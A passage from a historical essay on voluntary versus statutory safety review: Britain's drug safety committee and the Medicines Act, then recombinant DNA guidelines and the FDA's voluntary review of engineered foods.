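The two answers agree for 1969, since 90.6 per cent of 848 is about 768, the total of the four outcomes. The Committee approved 82 per cent of these products and formally rejected only 4 per cent, but the rejection rate alone understates how strict the reviewers were. Most of the 75 stalled applications had failed because the company's evidence was still inadequate after requests for more, and companies that withdrew may well have done so to avoid a refusal. In total, 135 products, or more than one in six, were rejected, stalled or withdrawn.

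The outcomes listed for 1970 fall about 42 short of the number the percentage implies, and Alison did not explain the gap. Rejections rose from 4 per cent to roughly 9 per cent of the listed outcomes. Reviewers may have become stricter, or the applications may have been worse, but the figures don't show which.

Subtracting the reformulations leaves about 80 submissions in 1969 and 83 in 1970, presumably for drugs with a new active ingredient. These were the most likely to include another thalidomide, but Alison's breakdown does not give their outcomes, so the Committee could have rejected a third of them or hardly any. If the average review time of under three months covered every submission, it mostly reflected how long the Committee took over new versions of old drugs.

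The table also doesn't show how much harm the Committee prevented. Some of the 135 products would have been harmless, and companies dropped some dangerous drugs before submitting them because they expected trouble. A high approval rate could reflect a lax committee or an industry that had learned what it would have to prove.

### After a drug went on sale

A trial can easily miss a rare reaction. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial of 300 patients has about a 74 per cent chance of finding no case. The third sub-committee existed because trials could miss such reactions. In 1964 Dunlop asked doctors and dentists to report any suspected reaction to a drug, even if they could not prove that the drug was responsible. The Committee supplied them with prepaid yellow cards for their reports.

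Alison told Parliament in the same answer that during 1969 and 1970 the Committee received 792 reports about products with a new active ingredient that it had cleared since 1967. That number is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many patients took the drugs or how many reactions went unreported. Robinson refused to publish the cards as they came in for a similar reason. According to Hansard, he said they were not a reliable indicator of risk without further investigation, but he promised the widest publicity for any considered warning to the public.

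The Committee issued its warnings to doctors as yellow leaflets. Wellcome Collection lists the first four, which appeared between February 1964 and January 1967. The first was about monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a class of antidepressants, and the fourth about the antibiotic chloramphenicol.

When a drug already on sale looked dangerous, the Committee again relied on persuasion. Sir Keith Joseph, the minister responsible for health in 1972, said that neither the Committee nor its successor had recommended completely withdrawing any product referred to them in the previous five years. They had asked for restrictions on sale, label warnings and narrower uses, and the companies had agreed every time. Companies had also withdrawn products in a number of other cases after informal talks with the Committee's staff, though Hansard does not give an exact count.

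Ibufenac seems to belong to that uncounted group. The anti-inflammatory drug went on sale in 1966, when the two gates were already in operation, and its maker, Boots, withdrew it in 1968 because it damaged some patients' livers. Benziodarone, a heart drug, had left the British market in 1964 after cases of jaundice, too early for the screening of new drugs to have made much difference. The Spectator's claim in 1970 that the Committee had not made "a single important boob" was therefore a little generous, although small trials tend to miss liver damage of this sort.

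The deaths of young asthmatics were a bigger problem. Asthma deaths in Britain rose greatly between 1961 and 1967, as did the use of pressurised inhalers, most of which contained isoprenaline, a drug that opens the airways. According to *β-Adrenergic bronchodilators and sudden death in asthmatics*, patients could buy these inhalers over the counter. The inhalers were in use before the Committee existed, so neither gate had applied to them.

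Early in 1966 a doctor, Morrison Smith, drew attention to the rising death rate, and a long correspondence in the medical journals followed. The yellow cards were poorly suited to this kind of problem because a doctor had to suspect the inhaler before filling one in, and asthma was the obvious explanation when an asthmatic patient died.

In June 1967 the Committee sent doctors a leaflet about the risk of overdosing and held a press conference. At the Committee's request, manufacturers put warnings on the containers and prepared leaflets for patients, according to Hansard (1968). The Committee acted before Speizer, Doll and colleagues published their detailed inquiry, *Investigation into use of drugs preceding death from asthma* (1968). They studied all 184 deaths attributed to asthma among people aged 5 to 34 in England and Wales over six months, and obtained information from family doctors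 about 177 of them.

The Committee, a voluntary body, had identified a risk with the inhalers but could not make them prescription-only. In July 1968 Robinson said that the Home Secretary would do this by amending the Poisons Rules, an existing set of statutory controls (Hansard, 1968).

By 1972 the asthma death rate had fallen almost to its earlier level, and Alison, in Hansard (1972), presented the fall as following the warning. The timing supports this, since deaths began to fall in 1967, before sales were restricted. But the use of inhalers of this type declined only modestly, and a later review, *Fenoterol and asthma deaths*, reported that subsequent studies had attributed the deaths to poor assessment and treatment of asthma attacks instead. The two explanations may overlap, because a patient who keeps using an inhaler during a severe attack may reach hospital too late. The warning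 probably saved some lives, but nobody can say with confidence how many.

The Committee's remit also left out whether a drug worked, which American law had covered since 1962. Dunlop's reviewers considered efficacy only in relation to safety. In November 1970 the FDA listed 369 products from which it intended to withdraw approval, many for lack of substantial evidence that they were effective. The Committee found 90 identical or very similar products on sale in Britain. It concluded that those sold directly to the public were not hazardous enough to withdraw, and that the prescription medicines had no special dangers that doctors did not already know about. Joseph accepted this advice and took no further action, according to Hansard (1971).

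British doctors did get some guidance on efficacy from a separate committee, which Lord Cohen had also chaired. It sorted new drugs into five classes, from those of proved value to those of little or none. Lord Taylor believed that a poor classification eventually ended a drug's sales, but he admitted that some poorly classified drugs sold well at first.

Oral contraceptives were a harder test of the Committee's judgement, because healthy women took them for years. Very high doses of mestranol, the oestrogen in many brands of the Pill, damaged the livers of rats. In response, the Committee issued a statement pointing out, as Wilson reported, that rats' livers are notoriously prone to such reactions. The Committee did not advise women to stop taking the Pill, but it recommended long-term studies of liver function.

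Blood clots turned out to be the more serious danger. The Committee's staff compared the number of clots reported on yellow cards for each brand with its share of sales, and found that pills with more oestrogen had more than their share of reports. Doctors reported only a fraction of cases, but the comparison was still valid as long as they under-reported every brand to about the same extent. The Committee decided to advise doctors to prescribe pills containing no more than 50 micrograms of oestrogen.

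In December 1969 the finding leaked to the press before the Committee had told the medical profession. The Committee had to announce its advice in a hurry, and many doctors first heard of it from newspapers or worried patients.

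## From the voluntary committee to the Medicines Act, 1963 to 1982

The Committee on Safety of Drugs worked well enough that people asked why Britain also needed a law. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and from September 1971 a company needed a licence to sell a new medicine. Ten years later, two economists were discussing whether to return to the voluntary system.

### The case for a statute

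Sir Hugh Linstead and John Grosset, the only pharmacists on Lord Cohen's sub-committee, were the two members who dissented in 1963. According to *The Regulation of Medicinal Products* (Fitzgerald, 1998), they feared that a voluntary scheme would give the "appearance of safety without the reality", because it depended on the whole industry's cooperation and had only a few weak sanctions. They also knew of no comparable country that had managed without statutory control.

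They were too gloomy about cooperation. Fitzgerald counts only three instances between 1964 and 1971 in which the Committee had to tell ministers that a company was selling products it had not approved. (The count apparently leaves out the early lapses that ministers put down to misunderstanding.)

The rest of the dissent has held up better. Linstead and Grosset listed eight gaps in the plan, and most had little to do with whether companies submitted their new drugs. A company could get a drug approved for one purpose and later recommend it to doctors for another, or change its formulation. Nobody controlled how most medicines were made, and nobody could require an expiry date on the label or keep a new drug prescription-only until its safety was beyond question. Full compliance would not have closed these gaps, because complying meant only submitting new drugs and waiting for an answer.

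The majority agreed that Britain needed a law but disagreed about when. They thought that drafting one would require a review of the whole field. Kenneth Robinson, then Labour's health spokesman, replied in the Commons in May 1963 that a government working party set up in 1959 had already completed such a review, and that ministers still had no bill in draft.

Robinson became Minister of Health the next year and took more than three years to produce his own bill. In April 1966 he told the Commons that legislation was necessary but would have to wait for parliamentary time, and that the professions and the industry were meanwhile cooperating fully, according to Hansard (1966). This was close to the position he had attacked in opposition, but the voluntary scheme was working, which made it easy for ministers of either party to wait.

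The Committee reported in 1966 that the lack of statutory powers had not hampered it, but that the arrangements ought to have a permanent legal basis. It also pointed out that it had little or no control over labelling, efficacy or medicines that were on sale before 1964.

In May 1965 the government had set up another committee, under Lord Sainsbury, to examine the drug industry's relationship with the National Health Service. It reported in September 1967. Social Audit, a consumer organisation, presents the Medicines Act as the response to its recommendations. The Sainsbury Committee may have added momentum, but Robinson had promised legislation 17 months before it reported, and his White Paper on the new law came out in the same month as its report. (Social Audit's account also has Richard Crossman introducing the Act, when it was Robinson who presented the bill, so it is not a careful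 guide.)

Ministers wrote in the White Paper that the voluntary scheme had the industry's full support and that statutory backing would give "greater reassurance". They did not claim that the scheme was failing.

### The case for leaving it alone

The Spectator attacked the change in November 1970, two years after the Act was passed but before licensing had started. Its columnist hoped that Sir Keith Joseph, the new minister, would cancel the whole scheme to save money. He wrote that the voluntary committee cost a fraction of what the Americans spent on the FDA, but he gave no figures, and the FDA also regulated food.

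He was harsher about the new Medicines Commission, which he called "adipose" and ill-assorted. Its members included four doctors, two vets, an expert on animal nutrition and a magistrate. He thought that others were already doing most of its intended work. The General Medical Council published the British Pharmacopoeia, the book of official standards for medicines, and he had checked advertisements himself for several years at the *British Medical Journal* with the help of a panel of advisers.

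William Inman, who helped to develop the yellow cards, and two colleagues wrote in 1978 that the Committee could deal rapidly with submissions (quoted in Hartley and Maynard, *The Costs and Benefits of Regulating New Product Development in the UK*, 1982).

The Spectator's columnist attributed the change to Robinson's pride. Robinson had said in 1963 that the scheme would not work and that Labour would never accept it, and the columnist thought he could not admit that it had succeeded. Pride may have played a part, but it does not explain why the Committee had asked for a law or why Dunlop agreed to chair the Commission.

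The columnist also did not address how abandoning an Act that Parliament had passed would have given companies less reason to believe the threat of legislation, which he thought had made them comply. And he judged the Committee on the job it had accepted, which did not cover factories, labels or older medicines.

### From promise to licence

Robinson presented the Medicines Bill on 2 February 1968, and it became law on 25 October. The Act had 136 sections, and ministers brought it into force in stages. It created the Medicines Commission, a body of independent experts that advised ministers and recommended which specialist committees to appoint. In 1970 ministers set up the Committee on Safety of Medicines to replace Dunlop's committee.

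The detailed licensing rules took longer. The Commission admitted in its first annual report that it was impatient with the delay, which it blamed on the amount of preparatory work and consultation. Licensing began on 1 September 1971, almost three years after the Act passed and eight years after the first meeting of the voluntary committee, which was meant to be interim. The committee's reviewers still had 244 undecided applications, which companies had to convert into applications under the new law.

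Most of the voluntary committee's procedure continued under the Medicines Act. The checks before clinical trials and before marketing became the clinical trial certificate and the product licence. Outside experts still judged the company's own data, and doctors still reported suspected adverse reactions on yellow cards. Roland Moyle, a health minister, told the Commons on 21 June 1978 that the old committee's safety requirements had "broadly corresponded" to those for a licence (Hansard, 1978).

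The experts still only gave advice. Ministers, acting through the Medicines Division of the health department, had the power to refuse a licence, but they had to consult the appropriate committee or the Commission before refusing one on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy. Dunlop's staff had settled disputes over refusals by telephone, but now an applicant could take its case to the Commission if the committee advised refusal.

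Several requirements were new. Besides showing that its product was safe, an applicant had to show that it worked and could be made to a consistent quality. Manufacturers, importers and wholesalers also needed licences, and government inspectors visited factories. After a launch, the company had to pass on reports of adverse effects and anything else that cast doubt on its original evidence. Selling a medicine without the required licence, or stocking it for sale, became a criminal offence. Fitzgerald, who compiled a list of prosecutions from official newsletters, thought the fines were too low for the seriousness of the offences.

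Fitzgerald's totals for the voluntary committee and Moyle's answer of 9 June 1978 in Hansard (1978) allow a rough comparison of how often reviewers refused applications without and with legal power. The comparison covers only applications that had reached an outcome.

| Outcome | Voluntary committee, 1964–71 | Product licences, 1971–77 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 4,935 (85%) | 2,342 (71%) |
| Refused | 254 (4%) | 103 (3%) |
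| Withdrawn or not pursued | 621 (11%) | 850 (26%) |

The share of applications refused hardly changed, while the share withdrawn more than doubled. Moyle said that some companies withdrew over safety problems and others for commercial reasons, but he did not separate the two. The first column also includes applications for clinical trials, which the second leaves out. The higher rate of withdrawal may therefore reflect tougher reviewers, the new tests of efficacy and quality, or a different mix of applications. But under both systems, far more applications were withdrawn than refused.

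### Thirty-six thousand licences of right

In 1972 the health department granted licences of right to 36,000 products without referring any of them to the Committee on Safety of Medicines.

Some of these products had passed Dunlop's committee since 1964. For the rest, the department had no comprehensive information on what testing anyone had done. It could require the holder of a licence of right to supply the same evidence as a new applicant, but ministers did not appoint a committee to review that evidence, the Committee on the Review of Medicines, until 1975.

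The prospect of review led companies to withdraw many older products before the new committee had judged them. According to Hartley and Maynard, companies voluntarily surrendered some 10,000 licences after the committee made its first enquiries. By June 1978 the number of these older products on the market had fallen to 23,000. Makers presumably could not or would not defend some of the withdrawn products, though others may have sold too little to justify the paperwork.

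The remaining 23,000 were a very large job for a part-time committee. In 1978 it met six times, for about two and a half hours each time, to consider cases that officials had prepared. The law's full standards did not yet cover most of the medicines that British patients were taking.

### What the Act cost

Keith Hartley and Alan Maynard, economists at the University of York, made one of the first attempts to measure the Act's effects. In February 1980 they sent a questionnaire to 25 drug companies, some chosen by the manufacturers' association and others at random. They received 16 replies, which covered 17 companies and almost three-quarters of the industry's employees. The Office of Health Economics, which the manufacturers' association had founded, published the results in March 1982.

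Every company said that new drugs now took longer to develop, and 13 ranked this as the Act's most important effect. Only two put improved patient safety among their top five. They typically estimated that a drug took 8 to 10 years to get from patent to market and would have taken six without the Act.

Companies had to submit about 1,600 pages for a trial certificate on a new active substance and 2,500 for a licence. Most blamed slow decisions on a shortage of qualified government staff, and one estimated that professionals examined its submission on only about 20 days. Another complained that the legal framework left less room for settling problems informally, as The Spectator had predicted.

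Hartley and Maynard put the cost to the industry at about £32 million a year in 1979 prices, or £25 million after subtracting the cost of checks that companies would have made anyway. Their best guess for the cost to society as a whole was £36 million, with an upper limit of £66 million.

These totals are less reliable than they look. Nearly half of the £32 million is profit lost through delay, a figure based on estimates from eight companies. Their estimates of the loss per product add up to £21.65 million, including £15 million from a single company. The authors used the average estimate. Using the median, £0.5 million, would reduce the annual loss from £15 million to roughly £3 million.

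Hartley and Maynard also asked companies for the dates on which they had developed particular drugs, which should be better evidence than opinions. Twelve drugs begun between 1958 and 1965 and on sale by 1969 took an average of five years and four months from first synthesis to the British market. Another 17, begun before 1968 but not on sale until 1970 or later, took an average of nine years and eleven months. Since companies blamed the Act for about half of the increase, Hartley and Maynard attributed about 2.3 years of delay to it.

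Part of that difference came from how the drugs were sorted. If a company made two compounds in 1965 and one took four years to reach patients while the other took ten, the first counted as "before" the Act and the second as "after" it. The dividing line was also in the wrong place for testing the effect of legal force, because any drug cleared in 1970 or the first eight months of 1971 had still gone through the voluntary committee. A third group, of drugs begun in 1968 or later, averaged six years and ten months, but only five drugs had complete enough dates, and the group was biased towards drugs that were developed quickly.

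Review time is a cleaner measure. Reviewers took under 8 months in total to decide on trials and marketing for the first group, and 15 months for the last. The increase of about seven months is substantial, but much smaller than 2.3 years.

Even a perfect set of dates could not show the effect of legal force alone, because the Act made review compulsory at the same time as it added efficacy, quality and much more documentation. Toxicology was also becoming more elaborate, and all 13 companies that answered the question said that foreign regulation had affected their British research spending. One said that it would have had to do all the extra tests anyway to sell its drugs overseas, particularly in the United States. Britain never had two groups of companies facing the same requirements in the same years with only one group under a legal obligation, which is the comparison needed to isolate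 the effect of compulsion.

The survey is least informative about less reputable firms, for which compulsion mattered most. Several respondents said the Act had protected patients from such firms, while good companies had already met its standards. Hartley and Maynard did not survey companies that had left the industry since 1968, and they acknowledged that this could make them underestimate both the costs and the gains in safety. The careful firms were therefore describing what the Act had cost them, although much of its purpose was to control other firms.

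### Whether to go back

Hartley and Maynard concluded that the Act's costs probably exceeded its benefits, although they had not put a value on the benefits. One of their options was to dismantle the licensing system and return to voluntary review like that of Dunlop's committee, possibly with a fund to compensate injured patients or a rule making manufacturers liable for defective products. They conceded that full abolition might let inferior drugs back onto the market.

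Hartley and Maynard found that all the companies they surveyed wanted to modify the Act, but none wanted to abolish it. They suggested that abolition seemed unrealistic while other countries kept their own rules, or that established companies liked being protected from new competitors. Both explanations are plausible, though a company would have been unlikely to admit the second in a questionnaire.

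Companies most wanted an easier route into clinical trials. Six also asked for quicker decisions, and one proposed that a company could go ahead if it had heard nothing within, say, three months. By the time the survey appeared, the government had introduced a scheme that exempted suitable trials from the full certificate. The Office of Health Economics' director wrote in January 1982 that the scheme had substantially reduced the delays. Ministers made the exemption under the existing Act, so at least some of the delay had come from how officials used their legal powers and could be reduced without giving those powers up.

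### The American comparison

Drug companies in the United States had needed the FDA's permission since 1938, so the country did not have to choose between a voluntary committee and a law in 1962. Senator Kefauver's bill to strengthen the existing law had nearly failed when news of thalidomide renewed support for it. The resulting amendments tightened the safety rules for clinical trials, required proof that drugs worked, and ended the 60-day default rule.

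Critics soon argued that American patients were getting new medicines too late. The pharmacologist William Wardell called the delay the "drug lag" and compared the drugs on sale in the United States and Britain. Hartley and Maynard modelled their questions about development dates on his work. They also repeat the critics' most dramatic claim, that an 11-year delay in introducing beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, killed a quarter of a million Americans.

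That comes to about 23,000 deaths a year. The estimate depends on how many patients would have taken the drugs and how many they would have saved, and Hartley and Maynard do not give the calculation. It also counts only deaths caused by waiting, and leaves out harm from drugs that British patients did receive, such as practolol, a beta-blocker that damaged some people's eyes and skin. Delay can kill people, but this figure is too poorly supported to show how many.

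The American delays were not uniform either. One company in the survey rated Britain's licensing system as faster than the FDA, but others listed the United States among the countries that dealt with clinical trial applications within 30 days. In Britain, these applications typically took more than seven months. The number of new active substances reaching the British market fell from 30 or 40 a year in 1960 to between 15 and 20 by the mid-1970s. Over that period Britain moved from no review to voluntary review and then to licensing, so the American amendments cannot fully explain a shortage of new drugs.

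Congress was adding requirements to a system that was already compulsory. The American experience is therefore evidence about the drawbacks of requiring more proof, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a voluntary review becomes a legal requirement.

### Independence, secrecy and efficacy

The Medicines Act left some old objections to the voluntary scheme unanswered, including one about independence. Companies now paid fees that covered about 65 per cent of the civil service costs of licensing, much as Peter Emery had proposed in 1963, so the regulator depended partly on money from the firms it judged.

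Rejected applications remained almost as secret under the Medicines Act as they had been under the voluntary committee. In June 1978 the MP Jack Ashley asked for the names of all the drugs that had failed to get a licence. Moyle replied in Hansard that it was "not the practice to publish details of unsuccessful applications". Robinson had refused a similar request in 1965, when he wanted to keep publicity in reserve as a sanction. By 1978 officials could use the courts instead, but doctors and patients still could not find out which products the experts had turned down.

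Under the Act's new efficacy test, the licensing authority had to ignore whether another medicine would work better, unless the comparison affected safety. A doctor could therefore take a new licence as evidence that a drug worked, but not that it worked better than older ones.

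## Recombinant DNA and engineered foods from 1974, where review continued without a premarket statute

A licensing law replaced Britain's voluntary drugs committee after eight years. American review of genetic engineering also began as a stopgap, in 1974, but it continued into 2026. By then Congress had still passed no general law on recombinant DNA research, and companies could sell most foods from engineered plants without government approval.

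Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece of DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the new DNA whenever it divides and may also make the protein that the added gene encodes.

The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was working with DNA from a virus that carries tumour genes when a colleague warned him it might get into the bacteria. Berg put off the next stage of his research because he could not be certain his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

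### The moratorium and Asilomar

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to stop two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The scientists admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint a committee to write guidelines.

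Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had recently put a resistance gene into *E. coli*, so the request would delay their own work. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium. That is hard to verify for laboratories worldwide. Still, the request was narrow, and scientists met to reconsider the pause after only seven months.

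About 150 people, including 16 journalists and 4 lawyers, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, in a meeting now often cited as a model for governing AI. They decided that most recombinant DNA work could resume if laboratories took precautions in proportion to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from ordinary hygiene in a clinical laboratory to sealed rooms with airlocks and compulsory showers.

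DNA from mammals and birds, for example, might contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so work with it needed moderate-risk facilities. DNA from most cold-blooded animals needed only low-risk ones. Scientists were to postpone some experiments, including those with genes for toxins and those that used more than 10 litres of culture to make something potentially harmful.

Berg and colleagues called these classifications "interim assignments", and they wanted the precautions to be strictest at the start and to change as evidence came in.

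### How the NIH committee worked

The NIH set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, and the committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference ended. It debated three versions of the guidelines before NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued them on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the guidelines prohibited some experiments and gave each permitted type two ratings, the first for physical containment. A P1 laboratory resembled an ordinary hospital laboratory, P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, and P3 kept air flowing inwards through the whole room. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

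The second rating, for biological containment, depended on how poorly the bacteria would survive if they escaped. EK1 used K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain so that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, they also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. Using a weaker strain could partly make up for less physical containment, which helped because few universities had a P4 laboratory.

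Much of the routine checking took place locally. Each university's biosafety committee had to review certain experiments before they began, and some experiments also needed the NIH's approval. The national committee examined the survival data for weakened bacteria, considered unusual proposals and recommended changes to the guidelines, but the NIH made the decisions. The committee had 14 members at first, all scientists. It asked for two lay members in 1976, and in 1978 it grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

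The NIH could not license experiments, but it could attach conditions to its grants. It funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so a university that ignored the guidelines risked losing money it could not easily replace. The National Science Foundation, the Department of Agriculture and other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules. Companies that paid for their own research had no grant to lose, and the NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) said only that the agency hoped to influence laboratories it did not fund.

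### Congress, the towns and the companies

Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy wrote to President Ford about this gap in July 1976. Ford set up a committee of federal agencies, which recommended in 1977 that Congress extend the guidelines to private industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year, and four committees heard more than 100 witnesses.

None of the bills reached the floor of either house, though two cleared their committees, S. 1217 in the Senate in July 1977 and H.R. 11192 in the House the following spring. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes wide disagreement among the sponsors. Some wanted to halt all the research until somebody had assessed the risk, while others wanted to license researchers and laboratories.

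Talbot attributes the failure to great disagreement over what the law should contain. The scientific case for urgency also weakened while Congress debated. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Their conclusion probably made a difficult bill easier to drop, although the House committees kept working on their bill for most of another year.

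Local politicians acted faster. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

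New York State, Maryland and at least five other towns also made the guidelines mandatory. (The National Library of Medicine's history says that no federal, state or local controls became law, but Talbot and Johnson both report otherwise.)

In January 1980 the NIH added a voluntary scheme to the guidelines for companies elsewhere. A company could register its experiments, have the NIH certify new strains and ask it to check the membership of the company's biosafety committee. The NIH also promised to protect trade secrets. Fifty-one companies had registered their committees by 1983, but Talbot does not say how many were doing this research, so we cannot tell what share did not register.

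Under the 1978 guidelines, certain experiments using more than 10 litres needed the NIH director's approval. Some companies submitted plans for the large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and interferon, although they were not required to. The committee studied these proposals carefully and recommended approval, and the NIH agreed. Federal approval was of obvious use to a company that planned to grow large volumes of engineered bacteria near a town where residents were worried.

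Senator Stevenson introduced a more modest bill in 1980. It would only have required people not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on it either.

### Loosening the guidelines

The NIH began to relax the rules within three years. Its December 1978 revision lowered the containment levels for most experiments, exempted the least hazardous, and let anyone propose a change. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a meeting, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and an official then announced a decision. The NIH used this procedure to amend the guidelines about every three months.

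About 80 per cent of studies used K-12. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment for some of these studies and told many researchers they had to notify only their local committee. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines.

In April 1981, David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary and abolishing the penalties for ignoring them. A working group objected, and its chairman, Susan Gottesman, drafted an alternative that simplified the rules but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The committee backed her version 17 to 3 in February 1982.

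Talbot wrote in 1983 that scientists had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years without demonstrating any hazard. That record alone could mean only that containment had worked. But the NIH had also paid for experiments to measure the risk, and the experts at Falmouth had concluded that the bacteria themselves were harmless, which is better evidence for relaxing the precautions.

According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), every institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research must still follow the guidelines, and some experiments need approval from both the NIH and a local committee before they start.

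### Britain makes notification compulsory

British ministers started with a similar committee, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which they appointed in 1976 to advise laboratories on precautions. Hansard (1976) lists its first members, who were mostly scientists and doctors but included men from the drug company Beecham and the chemical company ICI. Ministers added trade union nominees later.

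Companies worried about disclosing their plans to such a mixed group. In December 1977 the group agreed to show commercially sensitive proposals only to members who had signed a declaration of confidentiality and had no conflicting interest. According to Hansard (1978), the union nominees abstained from the vote and at first refused to sign, though three of the four later signed.

Voluntary notification was evidently not going smoothly. In Hansard's *Genetic Engineering and Manipulation*, the MP Leo Abse asked which companies the group had spoken to about industry's reluctance to notify, and Shirley Williams, the education secretary, named six, including Glaxo, Pfizer and ICI. She also said she had no reason to think that any laboratory was failing to notify. She may have been right, but the government had already decided not to rely on voluntary compliance.

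From 1 August 1978, anyone planning such an experiment had to notify both the advisory group and the Health and Safety Executive, the government's workplace safety inspectorate. Ministers did this without a new Act by making regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which already required every employer to protect workers and the public as far as was reasonably practicable.

This duty had more force than simple notification. Taylor, who was secretary of the committee that succeeded the group, explains in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* that inspectors could use the group's guidance to judge whether a laboratory was meeting its general legal duty. The inspectorate could prosecute an employer under the Act whether a grant or a company had paid for the experiment. Williams thought it premature to go further and license laboratories.

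The 1978 regulations covered making modified organisms but not using them later in factories or fields. For those uses, Britain again relied on voluntary notification, and a minister told the Commons in April 1983 that it was working satisfactorily (Hansard 1983). The government abolished the advisory group in 1984 because experts agreed that the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared", according to Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*. A new committee under the Health and Safety Commission took over its work.

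Ministers brought factory use and environmental release under the law in 1989. Scientists had to give at least 90 days' notice before releasing a modified organism. The same regulations reduced the paperwork for low-risk factory work by letting companies report it once a year, after it was done. European legislation then also required consent for releases and for the sale of products containing modified organisms. For work inside laboratories and factories, HSE's *GMOs and the law* states that medium-risk and high-risk projects now need the inspectorate's consent.

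### Foods from engineered plants

In 1992, when companies were preparing to sell engineered crops, the U.S. FDA chose voluntary review. It issued a policy statement that recommended procedures for testing foods from new plant varieties and encouraged companies to discuss the results with the agency before selling the foods.

A developer growing an experimental crop in the field can ask the FDA for an early evaluation of any new protein in the plant, in case a little of the crop accidentally gets into food. This evaluation covers only low-level, inadvertent exposure, so the FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* "anticipates" that a developer who decides to sell the variety will return for a full consultation.

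In a full consultation, the developer does its own safety assessment, gives the FDA the data, and discusses their scientific and legal implications with the agency. The two try to resolve any problems before the food goes on sale. The FDA then replies, usually to say that it has no further questions. This is clearance rather than approval, and the company remains responsible for the food's safety.

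The agency publishes a list of completed consultations, with the crop and new trait for each. The list does not show how many developers gave up after difficult questions, so outsiders cannot work out a refusal rate as they can for the British drugs committee.

The FDA had completed about 200 consultations by February 2026, according to the American Seed Trade Association. ASTA (2026) believes that nearly all transgenic varieties sold for food, meaning those with genes from another species, have gone through the process. This estimate comes from the industry's own trade body, but the FDA said much the same in 2001. Most of these varieties were widely grown field crops whose developers had not set out to change their nutritional value, so reviewers often saw similar cases.

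On 18 January 2001 the FDA published *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods*, a proposed rule that would have made its voluntary review compulsory. Companies would have had to submit their data at least 120 days before selling an engineered food. BioCentury's *FDA proposes new biotech food policies* (2001) reported that the change was widely expected and that the FDA stressed it was not proposing premarket approval.

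The agency extended the public comment period to May, but the rule never took effect. A new president took office two days after the proposal was published, which may have hurt its chances. The practical case for the rule was also weak, and it was easy to postpone, because companies were all already doing what it would require. The food retailers' association, FMI (2001), noted in its comments that the FDA believed the voluntary process had worked well and had covered every engineered food then on the market.

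In February 2024 the FDA extended the voluntary approach to genome-edited plants, whose developers alter the plant's existing DNA and do not necessarily add genes from another species. Developers can choose a full consultation or a less formal premarket meeting. Corteva's *Regulatory and Stakeholder Outreach Status* records a premarket meeting on 2 February 2026 about a disease-resistant corn. The Department of Agriculture had already decided that its biotechnology regulations did not apply to the corn, which was also exempt from the Environmental Protection Agency's rules, so the company could have skipped the meeting.

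### Why no statute followed

The simplest explanation for the lack of a statute is that the risk turned out to be small. Congress passed drug laws after the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide and the thalidomide disaster, but supporters of a recombinant DNA law never had a comparable event to point to. Without one, they could not revive their bills after 1978, and each relaxation of the guidelines made a statute look less necessary.

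But British officials had the same evidence and kept the legal duty to notify, making it lighter when they became less worried about a type of work. Low risk can therefore explain why the American rules became looser, but it does not fully explain why they stayed outside a statute.

Another possible explanation is that companies preferred voluntary review, as most presumably did, since it let them control their launch dates. Yet British companies were reluctant even to notify, and their government compelled them to do so within two years of setting up the advisory group. In the United States, most of the research took place in universities with public money, so companies were not the main subject of the guidelines. Because the NIH controlled that money, Congress had only a fairly small gap in oversight to close, and its members could not agree on how to close it.

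Companies' preferences may have mattered more for food. The FDA had a draft rule in 2001 and did not need a new Act to issue it, so deadlock in Congress cannot explain why the rule stalled. But it would be a guess to say that the industry stopped it. Developers who were consulting anyway had little to lose from compulsory notice, and some might have welcomed the reassurance it would give shoppers. British pesticide manufacturers had asked for a law once uncleared imports began to undercut them, but American seed companies had no such reason while nearly all their competitors took part in consultations.

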